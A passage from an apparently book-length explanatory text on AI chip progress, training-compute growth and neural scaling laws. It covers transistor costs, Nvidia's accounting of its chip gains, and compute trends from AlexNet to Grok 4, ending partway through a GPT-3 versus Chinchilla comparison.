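Part of the reason is SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, which stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. Random differences between very small transistors make it harder for a cell to hold its bit reliably, a problem ITRS had listed in 2015. TSMC's smallest SRAM cell shrank from 0.027 square micrometres in its 7-nanometre process to 0.021 in the next, and stayed the same size in the main version of the 3-nanometre process. AI chips need a lot of SRAM to keep data close to the arithmetic units, so they gain less from a new process than the increase in logic density alone would suggest.

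### The dispute over cost per transistor

In September 2022, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Moore's law was dead because wafers had become much more expensive. Within days, Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, replied that it was alive and well. Each had a commercial interest in his answer, since Huang was defending the prices of new graphics cards and Gelsinger was promoting Intel's manufacturing plans.

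By the roadmap's arithmetic, cost per transistor falls only if density rises faster than the price of a wafer. If density doubles, a manufacturer can charge 25% more for a wafer and still make transistors much cheaper, but if density rises by only 15%, the same price increase makes each transistor about 9% more expensive.

Manufacturers don't publish their costs, but one can calculate how many transistors a buyer gets for a dollar. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025, a Blackwell chip, has 13.6 times as many transistors as the P100, and Epoch AI put its price at 5.5 times the P100's after inflation. A dollar therefore buys about 2.5 times as many transistors as it did nine years earlier. If the industry had met the roadmap's targets, it would buy four to eight times as many. This comparison doesn't settle the dispute about manufacturing costs, because the price of a GB300 also covers far more memory,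 complicated packaging and Nvidia's profit. For buyers of AI chips, though, transistors have clearly become cheaper much more slowly than the industry had planned.

### Nvidia's account of its thousandfold gain

AI chips nevertheless improved far faster than transistor density. Nvidia's own explanation comes from two talks by Dally. *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt's post on the company's blog, summarizes the 2023 talk, in which Dally broke down the sources of a thousandfold gain over ten years in the speed at which a single chip runs trained networks. In the later talk, he extended the comparison to a 5,000-fold gain over twelve years, from Kepler (2012) to Blackwell.

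| Source of the gain | Ten years, to Hopper | Twelve years, to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | about 13 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Two dies per chip | – | 2 |
| All factors multiplied | 1,000 | about 5,000 |

(Dally gave no figure for instructions in the later talk. About 13 is what his other factors leave over.)

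Shorter number formats help because multiplication circuits, like long multiplication on paper, combine every digit of one number with every digit of the other. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. Kepler used 32-bit numbers for deep learning, and Blackwell can use 4-bit ones. Those three halvings would cut the energy of multiplication by up to a factor of 64. Dally credits them with a factor of 32, perhaps because other operations, such as addition, save less.

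Four bits can represent only 16 values, so Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, gives each small group of numbers its own scaling factor to fit those values to the range the group needs. The software can also clip rare extreme values to make the steps between the others finer. Dally claimed that this makes the format about as accurate as ordinary 6-bit numbers.

The gain from instructions comes from matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in a neural network. In Dally's example, fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a single multiplication and addition takes 1.5. In 2017, Nvidia added units that multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with one instruction. The 64 multiplications and 64 additions take about 110 picojoules, but preparing the instruction still takes 30. The total energy for each multiplication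 and addition therefore falls from 31.5 picojoules to 2.2, a factor of 14, which is close to the 12.5 that Nvidia attributes to its instructions.

The factor for skipping zeros comes from a more generous way of counting. Many weights in a trained network can be set to zero without much loss of accuracy. If half of them are zero in a suitable pattern, the chip can skip those multiplications, and Nvidia counts them as if they had been performed. A network without enough zeros gains nothing. Dally also admitted that Nvidia had "kind of cheated a little bit" with Blackwell by calling two dies one GPU. Without these two factors, the twelve-year gain is about 1,250-fold.

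Starting the comparison at Kepler also makes the gain look larger. Kepler was a chip for graphics and scientific computing, so part of the gain came from adapting a general design to deep learning, which can only happen once. Number formats can't keep getting shorter for long either, since going from 4 bits to 1 takes only two halvings.

Dally's breakdown probably also understates how much the manufacturing process contributed. He credits it only with the improvement in performance per watt. This makes sense for chips whose speed is limited by heat, but new processes also supplied additional transistors, and without those transistors Nvidia would have had much less room for the matrix units credited in the table.

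### The P100 against Rubin

The P100 was Nvidia's first data-centre chip to support fast 16-bit arithmetic. Rubin, Nvidia's newest, was in full production by late 2026. Nvidia lists Rubin's speed and memory, and the transistor count comes from SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). The power figure is less reliable because it comes from AgentWiki, which gives about 1.8 or 2.3 kilowatts depending on how the operator runs the chip.

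| | P100 (2016) | Rubin (2026) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 15.3 billion | 336 billion | 22-fold |
| Trillion FLOP/s, 64-bit | 5.3 | 33 | 6-fold |
| Trillion FLOP/s, 32-bit | 10.6 | 130 | 12-fold |
| Trillion FLOP/s, 16-bit | 21.2 | 4,000 | 190-fold |
| Memory | 16 GB | 288 GB | 18-fold |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 0.73 | 19.2 | 26-fold |
| Power | 300 W | 1,800–2,300 W | 6- to 8-fold |

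At 32 and 64 bits, speed grew less than the number of transistors. A weather simulation using 64-bit numbers therefore ran only six times as fast on a chip with 22 times as many transistors. Nvidia used most of the new transistors for matrix units that handle low-precision numbers, and at 16 bits the chip became 190 times as fast.

NVIDIA advertises Rubin's speed as 50 petaflops, or 50,000 trillion operations per second, with 4-bit numbers. That is about 2,400 times the P100's 16-bit speed, but 4-bit and 16-bit operations aren't equivalent, and NVIDIA notes that the figure includes operations skipped because they involve zeros. Without those, Rubin performs 35 petaflops at 4 bits during training.

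Other datasets show slower growth at 16 bits. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found an increase of 36% a year, or about 22-fold over a decade, not counting gains from matrix units and special number formats. Epoch AI found that the speed of the chips used in the largest training runs grew 1.4-fold a year from 2018, but 1.6-fold a year from 2017. The difference may well come from matrix units, which arrived in 2017 and gave a large one-time boost.

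Memory improved much less than 16-bit arithmetic. A chip can't multiply numbers until they arrive from memory, so many of Rubin's arithmetic units would sit idle if each number were used only once. Shorter formats help here too, because four 4-bit numbers take up the same space as one 16-bit number. Nvidia also uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor in the same package. The P100 already used HBM, but Rubin has 18 times as much.

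### Price-performance and energy efficiency

Most of Nvidia's AI chips have no list price, and the company hasn't published one for Rubin. Epoch AI estimated what buyers paid for 24 AI chips and calculated how much performance the average dollar bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. After inflation, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years.

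This growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled every year as buyers switched to Blackwell. A forecaster who looked at only the first 18 months would have concluded that progress had almost stopped. The 37-fold gain from the P100 to the GB300 over nine years amounts to a doubling every 1.7 years, nearly the same rate as in the full series. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found slower growth, with a doubling time of 2.07 years for graphics processors used in machine learning and 2.46 years for all graphics processors.

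The average also depends on who sells the chips. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e provided about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI prices Google's chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of the GB300 includes Nvidia's profit. Much of the gap may therefore reflect Nvidia's margin rather than better technology.

The energy efficiency of AI chips grew at a similar pace to Moore's law. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading chips had doubled every two years. At 40% a year, leading chips would perform about 29 times as many operations per joule after a decade. The table above implies a similar gain from the P100 to Rubin, of 25- to 31-fold at 16 bits.

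Most of that gain came before 2023, however. Epoch AI gives 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt for the H100 at 16 bits, and Rubin achieves only about 1.7 to 2.2 trillion. That is an increase of 25–60% in four years, whereas growth of 40% a year would have almost quadrupled efficiency. Recent designs have improved efficiency mostly at 4 and 8 bits, so whether the trend continues now depends on whether developers can use such short numbers.

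### The memory shortage of 2026

According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than processor dies, limited AI chip production in 2025. Even a manufacturer with plenty of finished dies can't sell them as AI chips without memory to package alongside them.

The shortage then spread to ordinary memory. HBM is made from the same kind of chips as the memory in phones and laptops, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of both. As they moved production to HBM and to memory for data centres, less was left for other buyers, and prices rose steeply from late 2025. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand.

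A memory shortage can raise the price of AI chips even when the processor itself gets cheaper to make. It is hard to tell how much the shortage has raised prices. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave price-performance growth of 49% a year, but the underlying price and sales data end in 2025, so the figure is not evidence that the shortage had little effect.

It also makes FLOP/s a less useful measure of a chip's value. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate from November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The first figure accounts for memory and communication between chips, which matter a great deal when a model produces long answers word by word.

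### In which senses Moore's law held

A doubling every two years would have multiplied the number of transistors by 32 between 2016 and 2026. Nvidia's largest chip has 22 times as many transistors as the P100, which is a doubling every 2.2 years and close to what Moore's law predicts. But this counts two dies as one chip. A single die has only about 11 times as many, a doubling every 2.9 years. Moore counted larger chips as part of the trend in 1975, so growth in area can fairly be included. Counting two joined dies as one chip is harder to justify, because they use as much silicon as two separate chips would.

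AI chips did not meet Intel's condition that cost should hardly rise, as the price of the GB300 shows. Buyers also pay for several times as much electricity.

Moore's law held best in the loose sense that covers any improvement in computers. Transistors improved more slowly than the law requires, but AI computation became 37 times cheaper between the P100 and the GB300, adjusted for the length of the numbers. A doubling every two years would have made it about 23 times cheaper, so someone who used Moore's law in 2016 to predict the price of computation for deep learning would have been slightly too cautious. The gain was much smaller for 32- and 64-bit arithmetic.

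## Why training compute outgrew Moore's law

Compute in the largest training runs has grown far faster than chips have improved. In *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew by a factor of 11.5 a year, compared with 1.4 under Moore's law. An addendum extended the data back to 1959 and showed that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, in line with Moore's law.

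Amodei and Hernandez chose fairly well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate how much. They counted operations where they could and otherwise used the hardware formula, then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the estimates.

The post's best-known figure is a 300,000-fold rise in training compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. This implies that AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI now lists 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which would make the rise only about 1,400-fold. The estimates may differ because most of the computation went into playing the games, which an estimate can include or leave out.

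The fast trend doesn't depend entirely on AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI estimated that Google's translation network of September 2016 took about 14,000 times as much compute to train as AlexNet, which is a doubling every 3.5 months over four years. This estimate is also uncertain, because it includes a factor of about 32 to allow for the larger dataset behind Google's product. Without that factor, the doubling time would be 5.5 months.

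OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, though chips also got faster. From 2012 to 2014, most large experiments ran on one to eight graphics processors. The simplest way to use more is to give each processor a copy of the network and different examples, then combine the resulting changes to the network. Beyond a certain number of examples per step, extra ones add little. In 2016 and 2017, researchers found ways to train on much larger batches of examples, as well as other methods that could use many chips. For example, Google trained 12,800 candidate networks on 800 graphics processors over 28 days to find the best design.

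OpenAI thought the trend could well continue for several more years. It estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computer hardware.

### The argument from budgets

Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated when the money would run out. He used a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure in the first version of OpenAI's post. At that rate, compute grows by about 1.03 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. The price of computation was falling by a factor of ten every 4 to 12 years, or by 0.08 to 0.25 orders of magnitude a year. The cost of the largest run therefore had to grow by 0.78 to 0.95 orders of magnitude a year, which means tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years. (Carey's own figures are 1.1 to 1.4 years because of a small slip in his formula, which hardly affects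 the result.)

Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share it had spent on the Manhattan Project. He calculated that companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. Even if new hardware made computation a thousand times cheaper, the trend would last only three or four years longer.

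Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise in *AI and Compute*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP, and cost about $450 at Google's rental prices. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, had used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, which would have cost $1.65 million if the chips had always run at full speed. On the 3.4-month trend, a single run would have needed over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, at a cost of more than $450 million. By October 2024, it would have cost more than a year of the Apollo programme at its peak share of GDP, and by June 2026, more than annual US GDP.

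Even if a dollar had bought twice as much computation every two years, the cost of training would have passed US GDP in May 2027, only 11 months later than at constant prices. The delay is short because training compute would have doubled seven times in the two years that price-performance took to double once.

An estimate based on the supply of chips gave a similar date. Lohn and Musser generously estimated that 35 million AI chips a year went into data centres. By December 2025, training a model that kept up with the trend would have required all of those chips for three years. Ten times as many chips would have postponed this by only a year.

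As these calculations implied, the 3.4-month trend did not last. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute expected from the trend at its release date. By July 2025, the trend would have reached about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times as much as the largest run Epoch AI lists.

Budget limits can't explain why growth in training compute slowed, though, because it slowed long before spending reached them. Lohn and Musser thought that GPT-3 had probably cost about $4.6 million, less than Carey's estimate for AlphaGo Zero and thousands of times below his limit for a company.

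Lohn and Musser also concluded that AI would soon have to rely less on additional compute, a prediction that held up badly. They expected that a model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and cost $200 million, and they doubted whether engineers could coordinate enough chips to train models that large. The largest networks no longer fitted on one chip, so engineers had to split each copy across hundreds of chips, which spent more and more time exchanging results. OpenAI released GPT-4 little more than a year after Lohn and Musser's paper. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 240,000 petaflop/s-days, which is more than half the compute that Lohn and Musser had considered a distant prospect.

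### Measuring the trend again

A trend line through a few record-breaking systems depends heavily on the first and last ones. For *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 systems from 1952 to 2022, compared with the 15 in Amodei and Hernandez's original trend. Most of the 123 had more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, a record result or an important practical use. To allow for errors in the compute estimates, Sevilla and colleagues repeatedly multiplied each estimate by a random number between a half and two and refitted the trend.

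"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months in ordinary systems. A separate group of larger systems, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, used about 100 times as much compute as ordinary systems of the same date, and their compute doubled every 9.9 months.

The doubling time came out longer than OpenAI's mainly because the new data covered more years. Between AlexNet and the end of 2017, the larger dataset also gives a short doubling time of 3.7 months. That period ended just after DeepMind had trained its enormous Go programs. In a series that continues to 2022, the same programs fall in the middle, so they raise the early part of the trend line and make later growth look slower. This also explains why Alex Lyzhov, who added seven newer models to OpenAI's list in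 2021, thought growth had almost stopped. He found that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

The separate trend for large systems is less certain. It is based on 16 systems that Sevilla and colleagues chose by eye, then set a numerical threshold to select the same ones. They were not confident in the distinction between these systems and the rest.

In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates and a simpler definition of the frontier, which included any model that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Frontier compute grew by a factor of 5.3 a year from 2010 to May 2024, but only 4.2 a year after about 2018. Including the two largest Go programs lowers the later figure to 3.3. Across all notable models, compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. Epoch AI summarized these rates as 4 to 5 times a year, or a doubling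 every five to six months.

Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the 2018 slowdown is that experiments in the early 2010s were small compared with the computers available, so researchers could scale up quickly once they saw that larger networks worked better. Runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP, however, needed large purpose-built clusters, which take time to plan and build. This explanation fits the costs better than the budget argument does, because runs were still cheap when the slowdown came.

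As a check, Epoch AI started from GPT-3 and projected growth of 4 to 5 times a year. This gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP at GPT-4's release date, and the estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25. But Epoch AI had fitted the growth rate to data that included GPT-4. Someone who knew only the models before GPT-3 would have found growth of 3.2 times a year for all notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Over the 2.8 years to GPT-4, those rates give 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the GPT-4 estimate but spans almost a factor of nine.

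### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI measured how three of the four factors in the hardware formula grew in the ten largest models of their time, starting in 2018. The last column of the table shows how much each factor would grow over ten years at its measured rate.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the growth | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | 41% | 190-fold |
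| Longer runs | 1.53 | 33% | 70-fold |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 27% | 31-fold |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17 | – | 1.6 million-fold |

The three rates multiply to only 3.65x a year, because Epoch AI doesn't know every factor for every model. Chips also seem to have spent slightly more of their time working, but data on this exist for only 22 models.

Faster chips alone would have increased training compute about 31-fold over the decade. Moore's law gives almost exactly the same growth for transistors, though the two figures need not match, because designers sped up AI chips largely by means other than adding transistors. A forecaster who predicted chip speeds correctly in 2016, but assumed that laboratories would keep using the same number of chips for the same number of days, would have underestimated training compute by a factor of tens of thousands.

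More chips and longer runs cost more money. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the cost of training 45 frontier models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. For each model, they added the value the hardware lost during the final training run to the cost of electricity. They calculated that loss from the prices of the chips, servers and network equipment, assuming the hardware lost about 28% of its value each year.

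By this method, the cost of training a frontier model grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). Costs based on rental prices are twice as high but grew at a similar rate, by a factor of 2.6 a year. If cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year while compute grew by a factor of 4.2, higher spending accounts for about three fifths of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale, and cheaper computation accounts for the rest.

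Cost estimates for single models are much less certain than the trend. Cottier and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero cost $600,000, while Carey had thought that its final run alone cost about $3 million. Cottier and colleagues estimate GPT-4's cost at $40 million, and consider such figures accurate only to within a factor of three or four. The final run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. Experiments and failed attempts raise the compute needed to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, and in the four projects that Cottier and colleagues studied closely, researchers' pay, including shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total cost.

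The cost of a training run also depends on whether one counts buying the hardware or only using it. The chips and other equipment that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy. That is 20 times the cost of the run itself, which includes only a small part of the purchase price because OpenAI could go on using the equipment afterwards. A laboratory has to raise the larger sum before training, or find a cloud company that will.

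### The largest runs up to late 2026

The table shows some of the largest runs in Epoch AI's series, with the version of AlphaGo from January 2016 for comparison.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | January 2016 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 1 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 160 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 26,000 |
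| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 110,000 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 260,000 |

The record for training compute grew 260,000-fold in the nine and a half years from AlphaGo to Grok 4, doubling every 6.3 months. GPT-4 used 16 times, and Grok 4 nearly 400 times, as much compute as Shakirov's half-billion-dollar fleet of graphics processors would have supplied in 100 days.

The series ends in September 2025, and the companies that build the largest closed models rarely publish the information needed to estimate their training compute. If growth continued at 4 to 5 times a year after Grok 4, the largest training run would reach about 4 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. This figure is an extrapolation, since the series has no estimates for 2026 models.

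Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each new GPT model had been roughly 100 times larger than the last, a pattern that implied about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. Post-training had started from a much smaller scale, so OpenAI could increase it greatly without a record-sized training run.

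OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was still projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to final training runs or serving users. Every trend in this section measures the compute of final training runs, which had become a small and variable part of what a laboratory uses.

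Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026, but the prediction cannot be checked without an estimate of the model's training compute.

### Limits on money, power and time

Several of the trends behind this growth can't continue for another decade. Cottier and colleagues projected that the cost of the largest training run, growing 2.4 times a year, would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, it would pass Carey's government limit of $200 billion in about 2032. The cost of buying the hardware would reach that limit sooner, in early 2029. Cottier and colleagues found that this cost grew 2.5 times a year, so from $800 million for GPT-4 it would reach about $25 billion by the end of 2026.

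Electricity makes up only 2–6% of the cost of developing a model, but getting enough of it to one place is harder than paying for it. The number of chips in a large run grew 1.69 times a year, and the power that Nvidia's largest chip draws has grown about 1.2 times a year since 2016, so the power demand of the largest run should roughly double every year. A cluster of 100,000 Rubin chips would draw about 180 to 230 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a forum post from before GPT-5, argued that land regulations, energy supply and construction time would slow growth unless the next models were good enough to help with research.

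The limit on run length is the most predictable one. A developer who starts a run later can use better chips and algorithms, so a very long run wastes its early months on ones that will soon be outdated. Suppose a run has to finish on a given date and lasts L years. Its useful computation is proportional to L × e^(−rL), where r is the combined rate at which chips and algorithms improve. This is greatest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, so r is the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, or about 1.4. The best length is therefore 0.71 years, about 8.6 months.

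The length of training runs for large language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow by a factor of about 2.7 a year instead of 4.2. That would still be far faster than Moore's law, but after five years the largest run would use about an eighth of the compute that the old trend predicts.

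Developers could compensate by adding chips more quickly, and they are no longer limited to the chips in a single data centre. According to *GPT 4.5*, a collection of notes on the model, OpenAI's chief system architect Amin Tootoonchian said the company had to train it across several clusters because no single cluster had enough compute. Epoch AI also thinks developers can add new chips to a run that has already started.

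Laboratories can also enlarge their final runs by moving chips from experiments instead of buying more. OpenAI similarly observed in 2018 that companies used most of their neural network computation to serve users and could redirect some of it to training. Such a shift can happen only once, but it can be large for a laboratory that spends most of its compute on experiments.

CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, projected that within expected limits on cost and hardware, training runs could become about a million times larger in effect than GPT-4's, counting better algorithms as well as more computation. It thought companies the size of today's technology giants could pay for this without government money or fundamental breakthroughs in chip design, but it was uncertain when training runs might reach that size.

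Which of these views proves right will probably depend on how much companies will spend. Carey set a company's limit at its entire research budget, at a time when AI earned little. Companies have since shown that they will spend much more if they expect the models to pay for themselves, but for spending to grow 2.4 times a year for another decade, their revenue from AI would have to grow nearly as fast. Otherwise, growth in training compute would fall towards the rate at which chips get cheaper. CSET thought in its *Summary of Scaling AI* that this was already beginning in the early 2020s. That was premature, since the compute used to train GPT-4 and Grok 4 was close to the trend of 4 to 5 times a year.

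## Scaling laws and better algorithms since 2017

The best language networks of 2016 were recurrent networks, which could not make full use of additional chips. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that such a network's memory after the tenth word depends on its memory after the ninth, so a program has to work through a text in order. It then has to work backward through the text, one word at a time, to calculate the changes to the weights. A text of 1,000 words takes 1,000 steps in each direction, however many chips are available. Engineers could train on more texts at once, but beyond a certain batch size, extra examples added little.

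### The transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a new kind of network that removed this bottleneck. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Every layer updates all the lists at once through an operation called attention.

For each token, the layer first computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the key of every token by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products, so a better match gets a higher score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. In "the cat slept because it was tired", the query of "it" might match the key of "cat" best, and the new list for "it" would then contain mostly information about the cat.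 For all tokens together, the formula is:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. Long keys tend to produce large scores, which can make the adjustments during training extremely small, so the formula divides the scores by √d. The original network made eight such comparisons in parallel in every layer, which let it track several relations between words. Attention ignores word order, so the transformer starts by adding numbers that encode each token's position.

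Within a layer, the network can process all tokens in parallel. During training, the program already has the whole text, so the network can predict every token at once, as long as a mask hides later tokens from each prediction. Writing new text still takes one step per token. Almost all of the work is multiplication of large matrices, which suited the matrix units that Nvidia added to its chips in the same year. But attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs quadruples when the text doubles in length.

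Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger network for three and a half days on eight P100 chips. It scored 41.8 BLEU on English-to-French translation, slightly better than the best combination of earlier networks, which had used about 50 times as much compute. The best earlier single network, which is a fairer comparison, scored 40.6 and had used about five times as much compute as theirs.

### The first scaling laws

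Once networks could use many chips, laboratories needed to know how much a larger one would gain them. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, had studied this at Baidu with older kinds of network, in experiments that took about 50 years of GPU time. They trained networks on a small part of a dataset, then on about twice as much, and so on, and looked for the best network size at each step. The error followed a power law:

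error = a × m^(−b)

Here m is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants that must be measured for each task. Every doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. The last column of the table follows from the exponents.

| Task | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling photographs | 0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Recognizing speech | 0.299 | 10 times |
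| Translating German into English | 0.128 | 220 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 39,000 times |

The tasks use different measures of error, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the comparison helps explain why networks had caught up with people at recognizing photographs by 2016 but could barely write a sensible sentence. Recognizing photographs required only moderately large datasets, while writing required far more text than anyone had used by then.

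Theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, and nobody could explain why the measured ones were so much smaller. The power law also stops holding when there is very little or very much data. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, the networks did no better than guessing. Some error also remains however much data there is, for example because people have mislabelled some of the pictures.

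Hestness and colleagues found that better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. Two quite different recurrent designs had almost exactly the same exponent for predicting words. The team concluded that researchers could compare designs on small datasets and expect the best one to remain the best on large datasets.

*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) notes that these results did not let anyone predict how well a particular network would perform. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues supplied formulas for making such predictions for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters (exponent 0.076), the number of training tokens (0.095) and training compute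 (0.050), provided that the other quantities did not limit it.

These improvements are slow. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by 5%, and ten times as much compute lowers it by 11%. Halving the loss takes a millionfold increase in compute. But perplexity grows exponentially with the loss, so halving the loss would reduce a perplexity of 100 to 10.

The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Anyone with enough chips could therefore get a better model by building a larger one, without a new design. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the loss leveling off, though they pointed out that it must do so before it reaches zero.

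They also confirmed that the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter for every token works for transformers. With N parameters and D training tokens, training compute is approximately

C = 6ND

This leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with each other. In a network whose lists are 1,600 numbers long, reading 1,024 tokens at a time, the comparisons add only about 5%. They would take as much computation as everything else if the text had 12 times as many tokens as each list has numbers, or about 19,000 tokens here.

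Kaplan and colleagues then calculated how best to divide a fixed amount of compute, C, between a larger network and more text. They found that the number of parameters should grow as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27. With ten times as much compute, the network should be 5.4 times larger but trained on only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to contradict the finding that loss falls faster with more text than with more parameters. The two results are consistent because a larger network learns more from each token, so it needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

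### GPT-3 and Chinchilla

GPT-3 was the first big test of these formulas. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight networks with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The loss stayed close to a power law up to about a hundred times more compute than Kaplan and colleagues had covered. This is better evidence than a good fit to old data, because OpenAI published the law before the result.

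However, the advice about how to divide compute between parameters and tokens was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 networks for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. According to later work summarized by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Kaplan and colleagues were misled because their networks were small, they left some parameters out of the count, and they used a warm-up period (in which training starts with smaller changes) of the same length for every run, which takes up a larger share of a short run.

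Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss with one formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. With loss measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits), the paper's constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

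To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table compares it with GPT-3. The last column shows the formula's prediction for a smaller network trained with GPT-3's compute and Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

| | GPT-3 | Chinchilla | GPT-3's compute, divided differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 175 billion | 70 billion | 51 billion |
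| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.03 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 3.15 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 3.15 × 10^23 |
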